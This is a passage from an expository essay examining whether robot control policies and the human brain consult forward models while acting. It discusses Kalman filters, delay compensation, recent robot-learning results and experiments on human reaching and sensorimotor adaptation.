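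The effect is clearer on CALVIN, where a simulated robot in an unfamiliar scene receives five instructions in a row and the score is the average number it completes before failing. The best policy, which used V-JEPA 2 features and only a quarter of its samples for actions, averaged 4.52 tasks, compared with 4.09 for its control. But the extra input had made the control worse than the plain action-only policy, which averaged 4.31, so the net gain was about 0.2 tasks. With DINOv3 features and the same division of samples, the score fell to 2.11.

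On four real tasks, the policy trained with Wan2.2 features earned 524 of 640 possible points, and the action-only policy earned 412. These tests did not include the matched controls, so the extra input may explain some of that gap. No policy trained on latent actions beat the action-only policy on any of the four tasks.

Shen and colleagues show that, with the same number of samples, a policy can learn more from predicting the consequences of actions than from further practice at imitating the actions, if the prediction target and the proportion of prediction in training are right. They did not equalise the amount of computation.

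Their design is also not a clear case of training-only prediction, because the auxiliary part of the network stays in place after training. When the robot acts, this part still exchanges information with the part that produces the action, but it receives no future image and nothing decodes a prediction from it. The weights trained for prediction therefore still help produce every action, although the network makes no prediction at run time.

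### Does it matter that the loss trains a forward model?

A policy that benefits from predicting the future might benefit just as much from being given a forecast. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* by varying the inputs to the video part of one architecture. Policies like these learn to produce actions by removing noise from them, so in joint training the video part usually receives noisy actions. When the noise is heavy, the video part learns little about what a particular action does.

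Su and colleagues therefore trained their policy, OneWM, on a mixture of examples. In 60% of them all the actions were noisy, in 25% the first part of the action chunk was clean, and in 15% the whole chunk was clean, so the network had to predict the visual consequences of exactly specified movements. They compared OneWM with a policy whose video part received no actions and another whose video part received only noisy ones. All three generate actions from the current observation, without using a predicted future.

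| Success rate (%) | No actions read | Noisy actions only | Mixture with clean actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 92.45 | 92.60 | 94.95 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 53.37 | 52.50 | 59.27 |

LIBERO-Plus changes the camera position, lighting, layout and other features of the LIBERO tasks. On RoboCasa365, where many tasks also require the simulated robot to move its base, OneWM's success rate was 36.68%, compared with 28.32% for the policy whose video part read no actions. Specified actions helped most when conditions differed from training or the scene was more complex.

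However, success on LIBERO-Plus fell to 38.01% when Su and colleagues raised the share of fully clean action chunks to 25% and cut the share of fully noisy ones to 30%. The robot has to generate its actions from noise, and this mixture gave it less training in doing so.

These results fit poorly with those of Ma and colleagues. In their experiments, success was 9 to 11 points higher when the future branch read noisy actions as well as the present during training than when it read only the present. Su and colleagues found almost no benefit from noisy actions. The two teams used different masks, tasks and numbers of trials, and either result could depend on such details.

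*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical still. It compared training objectives within one framework and found that auxiliary prediction generally lowered success on tasks like those in training. Under changed conditions, forecasting video from the instruction was relatively safe, while forward and inverse dynamics losses brought small gains at best and sometimes lowered success. There is now good evidence that predicting the future during training can improve a policy, but it is much less certain that learning a forward model has any special benefit.

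### What stays in the features, and what is gone

The best evidence about what remains inside a policy comes from a loss for predicting actions rather than observations. In *AdaPolicy* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026), the network produces an action chunk and an updated internal state. During training, a second action head must produce the next chunk from this state alone. It can do that well only if the state contains something about the situation the robot will be in after the current chunk. Yang, Su and colleagues observed that without this requirement, the state tends to become a near copy of the input.

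Yang and colleagues discard the second head after training. They trained probes to read information from the policy's internal states, and found that the extra loss made the future positions of objects easier to recover. The states also became more useful for planning towards future goals. Success on six real tasks rose from 77.0% to 86.3%. Information about the future can therefore remain in a policy after the head trained with it is removed. We also can't tell from that information which loss produced it, since this network never had to predict an image.

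However, an object's future position under the policy's usual behaviour is a forecast. Finding traces of a forward model would require varying the action. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proposes testing whether a probe can predict a physical quantity from the policy's representation together with a candidate action. Success would show that the representation contains enough information for such a prediction, but not that the policy makes one. If the representation contains the block's present position, a probe that also receives the push could learn the dynamics itself.

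The policy, then, keeps features shaped by how scenes change, and perhaps by how actions change them. Whether a functionalist should count such features as a model in use is a separate question. The policy loses the prediction that a comparator needs to compute $o' - p$, the actual observation minus the predicted one. In the small network, deleting $v$ removes $p$. The internal state $z$ remains, but it isn't an expected observation, so there is nothing to subtract from $o'$.

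Comparison also requires memory, and a policy can lose its memory when the prediction branch is removed. In the version that Ma and colleagues built on a vision-language model, the branch received a picture from 15 frames earlier as well as the current one, while the part that produces actions receives only the current pictures and the instruction. Removing the branch therefore removes the only view of the past along with the prediction. If the robot's last push sent the block north, the policy can still respond sensibly to the block's new position, but it responds just as it would if somebody had put the block there.

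## How does a forward model correct perception and movement during action?

Unlike a policy that has lost its prediction branch, a robot that still runs a forward model can repeatedly correct its perception and movement as it acts. It predicts what its action will do, compares the prediction with the sensor readings that follow, and uses the difference to correct its estimate of where things are, and so its next movement. None of this involves further training. *Physical AI* notes that new observations can change a robot's state estimate, and through it the next action, while the weights stay the same.

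### A hand on a ruler

Engineers often use a Kalman filter for these steps when sensors are noisy. For example, a robot hand slides along a ruler. The robot estimates that the hand is at 10 cm and commands a movement of 2 cm, so its forward model predicts 12 cm. The prediction could be off because the first estimate was uncertain and the motor is imprecise. We assume the prediction has a variance of 1 cm², which means a typical error of about 1 cm.

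The position sensor then reads 13 cm. This sensor is less reliable than the prediction, with a variance of 3. The filter subtracts the predicted position from the reading, which gives an error of 1 cm, and multiplies the error by a gain $K$:

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R} = \frac{1}{1+3} = 0.25, \qquad \hat x = 12 + 0.25\,(13-12) = 12.25 .$$

Here $P$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ is the variance of the sensor. The estimate moves a quarter of the way towards the reading because the sensor's variance is three times the prediction's. The new estimate's variance is $(1-K)P = 0.75$, which is lower than that of either the prediction or the sensor.

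The robot also uses the corrected estimate to adjust its movement. If the hand was meant to stop at 12 cm, the robot moves it back by 0.25 cm. A robot that relied on the sensor alone would move it back by 1 cm, and most of that would be a response to noise.

Now suppose the sensor reads 18 cm instead of 13. The prediction error is then 6 cm. If nothing unusual has happened, errors have a variance of $1+3=4$ and so a standard deviation of 2 cm. An error of at least three standard deviations, like this one, happens by chance about once in 370 readings. Something outside the robot has probably pushed the hand, unless the sensor is broken.

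The basic filter doesn't check whether something else moved the hand. It applies the same gain and returns 13.5 cm, which is badly wrong if the hand is near 18 cm. Engineers therefore often add a test for large errors. If the robot responds to a large error by raising the variance of its prediction from 1 to 27, for example, the gain becomes 0.9 and the estimate 17.4 cm. So the comparison can give the robot both a better estimate of the hand's position and evidence that something else moved it. The second is the perceptual use that Butlin and colleagues describe.

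Each step contributes something that the others can't replace:

- Without the prediction, the robot has only the reading, with its variance of 3, four times that of the filter's estimate. A reading of 18 tells it where the hand is, but not that the hand should have been somewhere else.
- Without the comparison, the robot has to add up its own commands. In this example each movement adds 0.25 to the variance, so after nine movements the estimate is as poor as the sensor, and it goes on getting worse. The robot never finds out about a push.
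- Without the correction, the robot could raise an alarm at 18 cm, but it would plan its next movement from 12.

The prediction is also less precise if it doesn't take the command as an input. Suppose the robot has learned only that its movements in this task average 2 cm, with a standard deviation of 4 cm. It still predicts 12, but the variance of the prediction is now $1+16=17$. A reading of 18 is then only 1.3 standard deviations away, which is too ordinary to reveal the push. After a reading of 13, the variance of the estimate is 2.55, only slightly lower than the sensor's own. Such a forecast does nearly as well as a forward model only when the task almost always requires the same movement.

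### When readings arrive late

Like noise, delay in the sensor readings is a problem. Suppose the hand starts at 10 cm, the target is at 20 cm, and at every step the robot commands a movement of half the distance that seems to remain. The readings are accurate but arrive two steps late.

| Position (cm) at step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the late reading | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 25 | 21.3 |
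| Acting on a prediction of the present | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 19.7 | 19.8 | 19.9 |

In the first row the robot commands 5 cm three times running, because its first movement hasn't yet shown up in the readings. The hand overshoots by 7.5 cm and later swings back to about 14 cm. In the second row the robot uses a forward model to work out where its commands have already taken the hand, and the hand never overshoots.

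Acting on the model alone would leave the robot with no way to notice a push. Otto Smith described a solution in 1957, for industrial processes in which the effect of opening a valve takes a long time to reach the sensor. The Smith predictor runs the model forward to the present, and also keeps the model's older output for comparison:

$$\hat x_t = m_t + (r_t - m_{t-d}),$$

where $m_t$ is the modelled position now, $r_t$ the reading that arrives now, and $d$ the delay. The reading describes the hand as it was $d$ steps ago, so the controller compares it with what the model gave for that moment. If the model is right and nothing interferes, the bracket is zero and the controller acts as if there were no delay.

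Suppose somebody pushes the hand 3 cm forward at step 2, so it is at 20.5 cm instead of 17.5. For two steps the robot carries on as before. At step 4 the reading of 20.5 arrives, the bracket becomes 3, and the estimate jumps from 19.4 to 22.4, the hand's actual position. So a forward model can remove the delay for effects of the robot's own actions, but not for events it could not predict.

The Smith predictor adds the whole error, however noisy the sensor is. The system by Friedrich and colleagues, which Butlin and colleagues give as a good example of AE-2, handles both noise and delay. It is a neural network that learns a model of its body and the noise levels while it acts, and at the same time learns to control its movements by trial and reward. It uses its prediction errors to correct its present estimate, with a learned gain, and to change the forward model's weights so that later predictions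 improve. Ma and colleagues delete their forward model after training, but this system still needs its own because the controller takes the corrected estimate as its input.

### Robots that act on a predicted present

Large robot policies also suffer from delay, mainly because the network takes time to compute. The arm can wait for the next actions, or it can keep moving while the network works from an image that is going out of date. A system called VLASH, as *EagleVLA* (2026) describes it, makes a simple correction to the joint positions $q$:

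$$q_{t+\Delta} = q_t + a_t + \dots + a_{t+\Delta-1} .$$

It takes the arm's position at the start of the computation and adds the actions that the arm will carry out during the $\Delta$ steps the computation lasts. Although this is only a sum, it is a forward model in the full sense, because it predicts a later input from the robot's own outputs. *EagleVLA* objects that the arm's future position gives no information about changes in the surroundings, and that the method becomes less effective as the delay grows.

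*Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LingBot-VA 2.0, which makes such a prediction for the camera image. While the robot executes one action chunk, the network uses that chunk and the history to predict how the scene will look when the chunk ends. It then generates the next chunk from the predicted scene, so that new actions are ready when the old ones run out. When the current chunk ends, the real image replaces the predicted one in the network's memory, and the next prediction starts from there. Zhang and colleagues explain that without this replacement, the network would continue from its own smooth predictions and ignore what had happened.

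This prediction depends on the robot's own action. Late in training, an extra loss trains the video part to predict the result of the action chunk being executed, whereas under the usual video loss it receives only earlier actions. LingBot-VA 2.0 therefore runs a forward model while it acts, and its next movements depend on the output, which appears to satisfy both clauses of AE-2.

Replacing the prediction with the observation is a limited kind of correction, however, like using a Kalman filter with a gain of 1. The system computes no error, so it can't use the prediction to reduce noise in the image, and it has no signal that the scene differs from the prediction. It also responds late to unexpected events, as the Smith predictor does. If a block slips during one chunk, the robot still executes the next chunk, which it generated from the predicted scene, and can only respond in the one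 after that.

LingBot-VA 2.0 succeeds in 93.8% of attempts on RoboTwin and 93.4% when the scenes vary, compared with 92.9% and 91.6% for its predecessor. The two models also differ in their pretraining and in how they encode images, so these figures don't show what the forward model contributes.

The benefit of predicting the present is much clearer in AHEAD, a system built for objects that move by themselves (Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2026, *Intercepting the Future*). It adds a small prediction network to OpenVLA, a pretrained policy whose weights stay fixed. AHEAD uses three successive images to estimate how fast each relevant image patch is moving and accelerating. It then predicts the policy's visual features a few steps ahead, stopping when the predictions become too uncertain. The policy receives these features in place of the current ones, so it reaches for where the object will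 be.

In one simulated task, AHEAD and five other policies all succeeded in 95% to 98% of attempts when the conveyor belt stood still. When the belt moved at 40 cm per second, AHEAD succeeded in 95.4% of attempts, and the best of the other policies succeeded in 47.2%. On a real arm, AHEAD caught 19 of 30 objects from a launcher, while six other policies caught none. But with a belt moving at 25 cm per second, AHEAD succeeded in only two of ten attempts on the real arm.

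But AHEAD doesn't take the robot's action as an input. Syed and colleagues distinguish changes the robot causes from those that happen independently, and designed AHEAD to anticipate the latter. Much of its success comes from simple kinematics. On objects moving at constant speed, a tracker that assumed constant acceleration and shifted the object to its expected place in the image averaged 86.8%, compared with 93.5% for AHEAD. AHEAD uses its predictions in control, unlike policies that predict only during training, but it models the motion of objects and not the effects of its own outputs. VLASH accounts only for the robot's actions. It therefore fits the wording of AE-2 better than AHEAD does, even though it just sums joint movements and AHEAD is a learned model that can catch a ball.

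### Observations that enter only as errors

PredVLA, a recurrent network that Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested on LIBERO, subtracts its predictions from its observations at every step, which LingBot-VA 2.0 and AHEAD never do. It has only 0.68 million trained weights. It predicts camera images and joint angles instead of receiving them as ordinary inputs, and only the prediction errors reach its internal state.

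At each step, PredVLA compares its predictions for the last 40 steps with what the sensors recorded. To reduce the errors, it makes ten small adjustments to a set of internal variables, leaving its weights unchanged, and recomputes its states from the adjusted variables. A penalty keeps these variables close to the values the network would have had without the observations, much as a low prediction variance keeps a Kalman filter's estimate near its prediction. The network then produces its next action from the latest state.

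PredVLA's image prediction depends on the robot's own action, because the visual part of the network receives the action output one step earlier, along with the predicted position of the arm. The network predicts the arm's position from the same internal state that produces the action, without taking the action as an input. When Sawada and Kasahara removed the connection to the visual part and retrained the network, success fell by 6.5, 11.8 and 3.3 percentage points on three sets of short tasks. This is weak evidence that information about its own actions helps PredVLA, because results varied by about as much between training runs and the connection also carries the predicted arm position.

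Switching off the correction is a cleaner test because it needs no retraining. It also leaves the robot blind, since observations reach it only through the correction. Success rates fell by 6 to 13 percentage points on each of four sets of tasks. On the short tasks, the blind robot still succeeded in 74% to 79% of attempts, so it must rely mostly on learned movements there, with little for the senses to correct. On a set of longer tasks, it succeeded in only 28% of attempts, compared with about 41% when the correction was on.

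Sawada and Kasahara report a much larger effect in the same experiments. A version of the network trained to predict its observations succeeded in 63.9% of attempts on the short tasks, compared with 11.6% for a version that received observations directly and predicted nothing. Neither version corrected itself from prediction errors while acting, so the 52-point gap reflects what the networks learned and is evidence about prediction losses. It is also weak evidence about larger policies, the best of which exceed 95% success on LIBERO.

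Another test confirms that the errors steer the arm. When false joint readings from an unrelated episode made up a quarter of the arm data in the window, success on one set of tasks fell by almost 50 points. False image data had far less effect.

PredVLA comes closer than the other robots here to what Butlin and colleagues describe. Its model includes effects of its own actions, prediction errors revise its estimate of the situation, and the revised estimate produces the next movement. It lacks a step for attributing a large error to an outside cause. Instead, it adjusts its state to fit whatever input arrives, like the basic filter that turns a reading of 18 into an estimate of 13.5. All the tests were in simulation, and none involved pushing the arm or moving an object during a task, so its response to such disturbances is unknown.

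### Checking whether the plan still holds

Explicit WAMs generate a video of the future but usually don't use it after producing their actions. Two systems from 2026 keep the video and compare it with what happens.

In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a small checking network, FFDC, to a WAM that produces up to 64 actions at a time. As the robot carries out these actions, FFDC receives the latest camera image, the predicted video, the remaining actions and information from the instruction, and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score falls below 0.5, the robot abandons the remaining actions and calls the WAM again.

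On six tasks with a real two-armed robot, the success rate was 75.0% with these checks and 61.7% when the robot always completed its 64 actions. The checks increased the number of calls to the WAM only slightly, from 6.4 to 6.6 per task. In simulation the gain was much smaller, from 87.4% to 88.2% over 50 RoboTwin tasks in varied scenes. When the same WAM replanned after every 16 actions regardless of what had happened, success in those scenes fell to 83.8%, so calling the WAM more often was no substitute for checking.

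The predicted video seems to help the checker. On the five hardest simulated tasks, the success rate was 76.4% with the full checker, 71.6% with a checker that didn't receive the video, and 74.0% with no checker. Checking the actual scene without the predicted video may be worse than not checking, though with 500 attempts per version, some of these differences could be due to chance.

The second system, FAVOR, also tries to recover from errors. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (Qin, Tan and Wang, 2026) starts from the version of Yuan and colleagues' policy that first generates a future and then infers the actions that lead there. A learned checker compares each stored frame of the generated future with the camera image taken at the corresponding moment. If they differ in a way that threatens the task, a vision-language model uses both images to generate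 a short instruction, such as "pick up the orange juice bottle", which the robot carries out before returning to the original task.

FAVOR is much better at detecting failures than at correcting them. With thresholds set to give false alarms in 5% of successful episodes, its checker detected 97.1% of failures on LIBERO, while measuring the difference between the two pictures detected 68% to 74%. Yet the success rate rose only from 97.85% to 98.10%, or about ten more successes in 4,000 attempts. On LIBERO-Plus, where there was far more room to improve, it rose from 72.60% to 72.98%, or about six more successes in 1,698 attempts.

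FAVOR generates a video from the current image and the instruction, and then generates the actions. The WAM that FFDC checks generates video and actions together from the same two inputs, so neither system predicts the result of a given action. Comparing the prediction with what happens shows whether the scene is following the plan.

The actions are meant to bring about exactly what the video shows, so these forecasts can serve as forward predictions as long as the actions are good. After a bad push, though, the robot gets the same mismatch as it would if somebody had knocked the table, as in the block example. Both checkers also receive the actions and might in principle learn to tell the two cases apart, but they are trained only to distinguish actions that are working from actions that aren't.

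FFDC also uses little of the information a comparison could provide. The error in a Kalman filter has a size and a direction, so it shows how far to move the estimate and which way. FFDC's score only determines whether to continue or start again. *ReEnvision* (2026) similarly criticizes such methods for not working out how a changed future affects each remaining action, so they may alter actions that were still fine or miss knock-on effects. FFDC and FAVOR do use predictions at run time to change what the robot does, but what they predict makes them weaker cases for AE-2 than PredVLA.

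The policy in *GreenWAM*, by Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026), generates video together with each set of movements, executes the first part of the set, takes a new picture and plans again. It never compares the new picture with its earlier prediction. Sidorov and colleagues made that comparison themselves, to study the policy. The network can also predict video from a given trajectory, but when it acts, it generates video and movements jointly from the current image, the joint positions and the instruction.

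Their measurements show that the accuracy of the robot's predictions was a useful warning signal, which the robot didn't use. In unfamiliar simulated scenes, it succeeded in 85% of the episodes with the most accurate predictions and 27% of those with the least accurate. When its predictions were accurate over the first 100 steps, it went on to succeed twice as often as when they were poor.

In familiar scenes a comparator would have helped much less. Sidorov and colleagues examined 20 failures in such scenes, and in 19 the policy had correctly predicted the scene, including the unwanted outcome, such as blocks stacked in the wrong order. Because the prediction matched the observation, a comparator would have had no error to correct, and it could not have detected that the predicted outcome was the wrong one.

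### Dreamer's recurrent state

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, are hard to place on either side. They learn a model of their environment and train their policies on sequences that the model generates, or "entirely in imagination", as Syed and colleagues put it. When a Dreamer agent acts, it doesn't generate such sequences. This makes it look like a case of training-only prediction, but part of the model keeps running:

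$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t, z_t).$$

The agent computes the recurrent state $h_t$ from the previous state and its last action, before using the new image $x_t$. It then combines $h_t$ with the image to infer $z_t$, a compact code for the present situation, and chooses its action from $h_t$ and $z_t$.

During training, another part of the model predicts the code from $h_t$ alone, and a loss penalises the difference between this prediction and the code that the agent infers with the image. Other parts reconstruct the image and predict the reward. The agent's actions don't depend on any of these outputs, so it can skip them all when it acts. It still computes the state from which it could make a prediction, and updates that state at every step with the action it has just taken.

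There is a good case for calling this run-time use. The recurrent state plays the same role as the predicted 12 cm in the Kalman filter, since it updates the old estimate using the agent's own action and is then combined with the new observation. The agent doesn't subtract the prediction from the observation, but state estimation doesn't strictly require that. The filter's answer is also a weighted average of the two, $0.75 \times 12 + 0.25 \times 13 = 12.25$, and a network can learn to do something similar without representing the error. Unlike policies that discard a prediction branch and keep traces of past prediction training in their weights, a Dreamer agent computes a new state from each action it takes.

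However, the recurrent state is not guaranteed to do this. If the image shows everything that matters, the network may learn to infer the code from the image and give the last action almost no weight. The state also becomes an expected observation only when the unused prediction part turns it into an expected code. Without that step, the agent has nothing to compare with what it sees. A surprising reading still enters the average, but the agent does not record that it was, say, three standard deviations from what its own action should have produced. Dreamer may therefore use its model to estimate where things are without the explicit comparison that would help it tell the effects of its own actions from everything else.

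## Does the human brain consult forward models while it moves?

Butlin and colleagues consider two uses of a forward model characteristic of embodied systems, and both ideas owe much to research on how people and other animals move. If the human brain used forward models to learn but moved without them, it would be odd to require a robot to consult one while it moves.

### Correcting a reach before feedback arrives

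*Forward modeling allows feedback control for fast reaching movements* (Desmurget and Grafton, 2000) reports that it takes at least 80 to 100 ms for something a person sees or feels to change a movement. A reach towards a visible target typically takes 300 to 700 ms. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 8 to 10 cm during the delay, so a correction based on the senses alone would be calculated for a position the hand has already left. For decades, this delay was the main reason to think that the brain prepares its muscle commands in advance and carries them out without sensory correction until near the end of a reach, when the hand is slow.

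Desmurget and Grafton review several results that don't fit this view. In one pointing experiment, people who had set off in the wrong direction began to correct their path within 45 ms, about half the time sensory feedback takes. In another series of experiments, Prablanc and colleagues moved the target slightly while the participants' eyes were jumping towards it. People see very little during such a jump, and the participants didn't notice the change. Their hands still began to curve smoothly towards the new position about 110 ms after setting off, whether or not they could see their arm.

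The brain's own commands are the obvious source of these early corrections. When experimenters shift a monkey's gaze just as it is about to look at a briefly flashed target, its eyes still land where the target appeared. They do so in complete darkness, and even after surgery has removed feedback from the eye muscles.

For reaching, Desmurget and Grafton give most weight to a patient who had lost the sense of where her limbs were. She pointed at targets without seeing her arm, and on some trials the target moved during her eye movement. She believed the target had stayed still but corrected her reach towards its new position, less accurately than other people did. Since she could neither see nor feel her arm, she could work out where it was only from her own motor commands.

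Her case doesn't quite prove that she had a forward model. If motor commands specify a final posture and the muscles then pull the arm there, her brain could have replaced the old target posture with a new one without estimating where the arm was on the way.

### Where people think an unseen hand is

Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, measured the estimate of hand position more directly. Eight men each made 300 movements. Each time, they saw their arm for two seconds, then the light went out and they slid one hand slowly along a line until they heard a tone. A motor pushed the hand along with 3 newtons of force, resisted it with the same force, or did neither. Each man then used his other hand to place a cursor where he thought his unseen thumb was.

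The men overestimated how far they had moved. Their average error rose to 0.9 cm after one second of movement and then slowly declined. The variance of their estimates also rose for about a second and then levelled off at roughly 2 cm². The helping force increased the average error and the resisting force reduced it, but neither changed the variance.

A Kalman filter that combines a prediction from motor commands with sensory feedback from the arm reproduces the pattern. Just after the light goes out, the filter relies mainly on the prediction, because the estimate of the starting position is still accurate. As prediction errors build up, it gives more weight to the feedback, and after about a second the weighting stays constant. Neither source reproduces the pattern alone. If the brain only added up its own commands, both the average error and the variance should have kept growing, and an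 estimate based only on feedback from the arm doesn't fit the results.

The filter overestimates distance only because Wolpert and colleagues set the effect of force on its estimate higher than the true value, so this part of the fit is less impressive than it looks. The experiment is good evidence that people combine predictions with sensation to judge where a hand is, but it doesn't show that they use this estimate to steer the hand, because the men reported the hand's position after it had stopped.

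### Disturbing the prediction during a reach

*Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum* (Miall, Christensen and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment on how people steer their hand movements. Participants moved their right hand slowly sideways without being able to see it. At an unpredictable moment, they heard a sound, which was the signal to point as fast as they could at a target they had seen earlier, so they needed to know where the moving hand was. On half of the trials, between the sound and the start of the reach, three magnetic pulses disturbed the right side of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain.

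In 32 people, the pulses increased the final pointing error by an average of 1.71 cm. Pulses to the neck or other parts of the brain, and startling noises, increased it by 1.07 to 1.23 cm. The initial direction of the reach is more informative than the final error. After a movement to the right, the reach began about 5° too far clockwise. In another 13 people, who had been moving to the left, it began about 3° too far anticlockwise.

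We would expect these errors if the brain planned each reach from a position the hand had already left. Miall and colleagues traced the paths backwards and found that the errors matched the hand's position 138 ms earlier in the first group and 134 ms earlier in the second. When the hand was still before the sound, an old estimate of its position would have been as good as a new one, and the pulses had no more effect than the control conditions.

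The pulses also startled people into reaching about 93 ms sooner, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. Startling noises shortened reaction times by almost as much, and reaches after these noises still began in the right direction.

This experiment is the closest human counterpart to switching off a robot's predictions while it acts. The reach went wrong at once, and in the direction expected if the brain had lost a current estimate. If the cerebellum had only helped to train the rest of the brain, the reach should have gone normally, because three pulses within a tenth of a second can't undo what a person has learned over a lifetime. A robot likewise moves normally after its engineers remove a training-only branch.

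The result doesn't show which computation the pulses disturbed. Miall and colleagues can't tell whether the estimate froze for a moment or the brain fell back on old sensory information. Some researchers think that the cerebellum produces motor commands instead of predicting their results, but disturbing those commands should also have spoiled reaches that started from a still hand. The pulses may have worked less well when the hand was still, though Miall and colleagues consider this unlikely.

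People also depend on such estimates less than the early corrections might suggest. Desmurget and Grafton describe an experiment of their own in which a single magnetic pulse over the parietal cortex, near the top and back of the brain, removed the usual corrections to moving targets, so the hand went to where the target had been. Reaches to stationary targets became less accurate but not erratic, so much of an ordinary reach must come from commands the brain prepared beforehand. Similarly, the robot network PredVLA still succeeded in most of the short tasks when Sawada and Kasahara switched off its corrections.

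More recent work mostly agrees. *Corticocerebellar Effective Connectivity During Adapting to vs. Ignoring Delayed Visual Movement Feedback* (2026) still names the cerebellum and the posterior parietal cortex as the probable sites of state estimation and forward modelling. *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus* (2026) cites recordings from mice in which activity in part of the cerebellum predicted the state of the premotor cortex well before a movement began. This shows that the cerebellum is active early enough to make predictions, but activity that predicts another brain area's state need not be a prediction of what the animal will see or feel.

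### Why a person's own touch feels weaker

The forward models discussed so far estimate where a limb is. Butlin and colleagues also want a forward model to explain changes in what a system perceives, an idea older than the research on reaching. In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the nervous system distinguishes eye movements from movements of the surroundings by keeping a copy of the motor command and using it to interpret sensory input.

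In the late 1990s, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues used this idea to study why people can hardly tickle themselves. Participants moved a robot arm with their left hand, and a second robot reproduced the movement by stroking their right palm. They found this less ticklish than the same stroke delivered by a robot without their help. The stroke felt more ticklish when the second robot lagged behind the hand, and the effect grew as the delay increased to 200 ms. Changing the direction of the stroke relative to the hand's movement had a similar effect.

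The left hand made the same kind of movement with and without the delay, so a general dulling of touch during movement can't explain the difference. The brain must have predicted when and where the touch would come, and weakened the sensation to the extent that the touch matched the prediction. This is close to what a comparator does, and closer than any of the reaching experiments to the perceptual use that Butlin and colleagues describe. It is also a run-time use, because the prediction depends on a movement the person is making at that moment.

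### Does the forward model also train the controller?

A person who keeps missing a target gradually learns to compensate. Wolpert et al. (1998) explain why this is harder than it sounds: people perceive a miss as a distance in space, but the part of the brain that issues commands needs to know how to change the commands. A forward model can translate one into the other. Let $u$ be the direction of the hand and $c$ the direction of a cursor that shows where the hand went, both measured from the target, so that $c = 0$ is a hit. The change in the next movement is then

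$$\Delta u = -\eta\, c\, \frac{\partial \hat c}{\partial u},$$

where $\hat c$ is the cursor direction that the model predicts and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. The last factor gives the model's answer to how the cursor would respond if the hand's direction changed. Ma and colleagues train their robot policies on a similar principle, by passing the prediction error back through the action.

Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021), in *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, doubt that people use a forward model to learn in this sort of task. In the prevailing theory, errors update a forward model, which the brain then uses to plan the next movement. In their alternative, direct policy learning, the brain uses errors to adjust the policy itself by a simple rule, without consulting a forward model. The last factor in the formula then always stays at 1.

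In most experiments, the two theories predict nearly the same behaviour. Suppose a computer shows the cursor 10° to the right of the hand. The cursor still follows every change in the hand's direction, so the last factor really is 1. With $\eta = 0.2$, the error falls from 10° to 8°, 6.4° and 5.1° over the next three movements, with or without a forward model.

A mirror reversal distinguishes the simple rule from a forward model. If the target lies on the axis of the mirror, then $c = -u$, and a hand 2° to the right produces a cursor 2° to the left. A person who follows the simple rule tries to bring the cursor back by moving further right, and the error grows to 2.4°, then 2.9°, then 3.5°. A forward model that had learned the reversal would supply −1 as the last factor, and the error would shrink.

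Across three experiments with 47 people, Hadjiosif and colleagues found that implicit adaptation, the part of learning that people don't control deliberately, made errors larger. This alone doesn't rule out a forward model. A very limited one, which could only learn that the cursor is some fixed distance to one side of the hand, would also make the person move further right. But they also examined how adaptation developed over time and differed between targets, and report that the pattern fits direct policy learning rather than learning based on a forward model.

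People can also re-aim deliberately, which might have distorted these results. Wang and Taylor, in *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal is in the correct coordinate system*, removed this possibility by fixing the cursor's path. Whichever way the hand moved, the cursor went to the mirror image of the target, and participants knew that they couldn't control its direction and should ignore it. The hands of 13 people still drifted in the direction that would have been wrong for a real mirror. After three days and more than 3,500 movements, the drift had weakened only moderately. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (Wilterson and Taylor, 2021), an earlier five-day study, also found that implicit learning did not adjust to a mirror reversal.

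The fixed path makes this a cleaner measure of automatic learning but a weaker test of forward models. The cursor's direction no longer depended on the hand, so an accurate forward model would have had no reversal to learn. In a second experiment with 24 people, however, Wang and Taylor found that implicit adaptation followed a different geometry when the cursor was mirrored than when it was rotated. Each geometry suited its case, although the adaptation still went in the wrong direction for the mirror. A learning process that countered every error in the same way shouldn't produce this difference.

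Other researchers defend a role for prediction. *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation* (Szarka, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants moved a cursor by pushing on a handle that didn't move. They adapted even though their hands stayed still, and Szarka and colleagues conclude that a prediction from the motor command contributes to the learning. This result is hard to reconcile with a third theory, proposed in *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* (Tsay, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which bases adaptation on the felt position of the hand. But it doesn't refute every form of direct policy learning, because a prediction could supply the error that then adjusts the policy by a fixed rule.

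This dispute is still open. *Visuomotor Memory Is Not Bound to Visual Motion* (2025) sets out both positions and notes that learning in a forward model appears to matter more than the alternative when researchers have measured both together. There may be no single answer. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* that implicit adaptation has several components with different goals.

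Little of this concerns the use of a forward model during movement, which is what matters for AE-2. Hadjiosif and colleagues accept that there is "clear evidence" of forward models that help people keep track of the body, but they dispute that people use these models to plan movements or to learn better ones. The fact that people correct a movement in the wrong direction when they first see it in a mirror, as Wang and Taylor note, is compatible with good state estimation, because a person can know exactly where the cursor is and still push it the wrong way.

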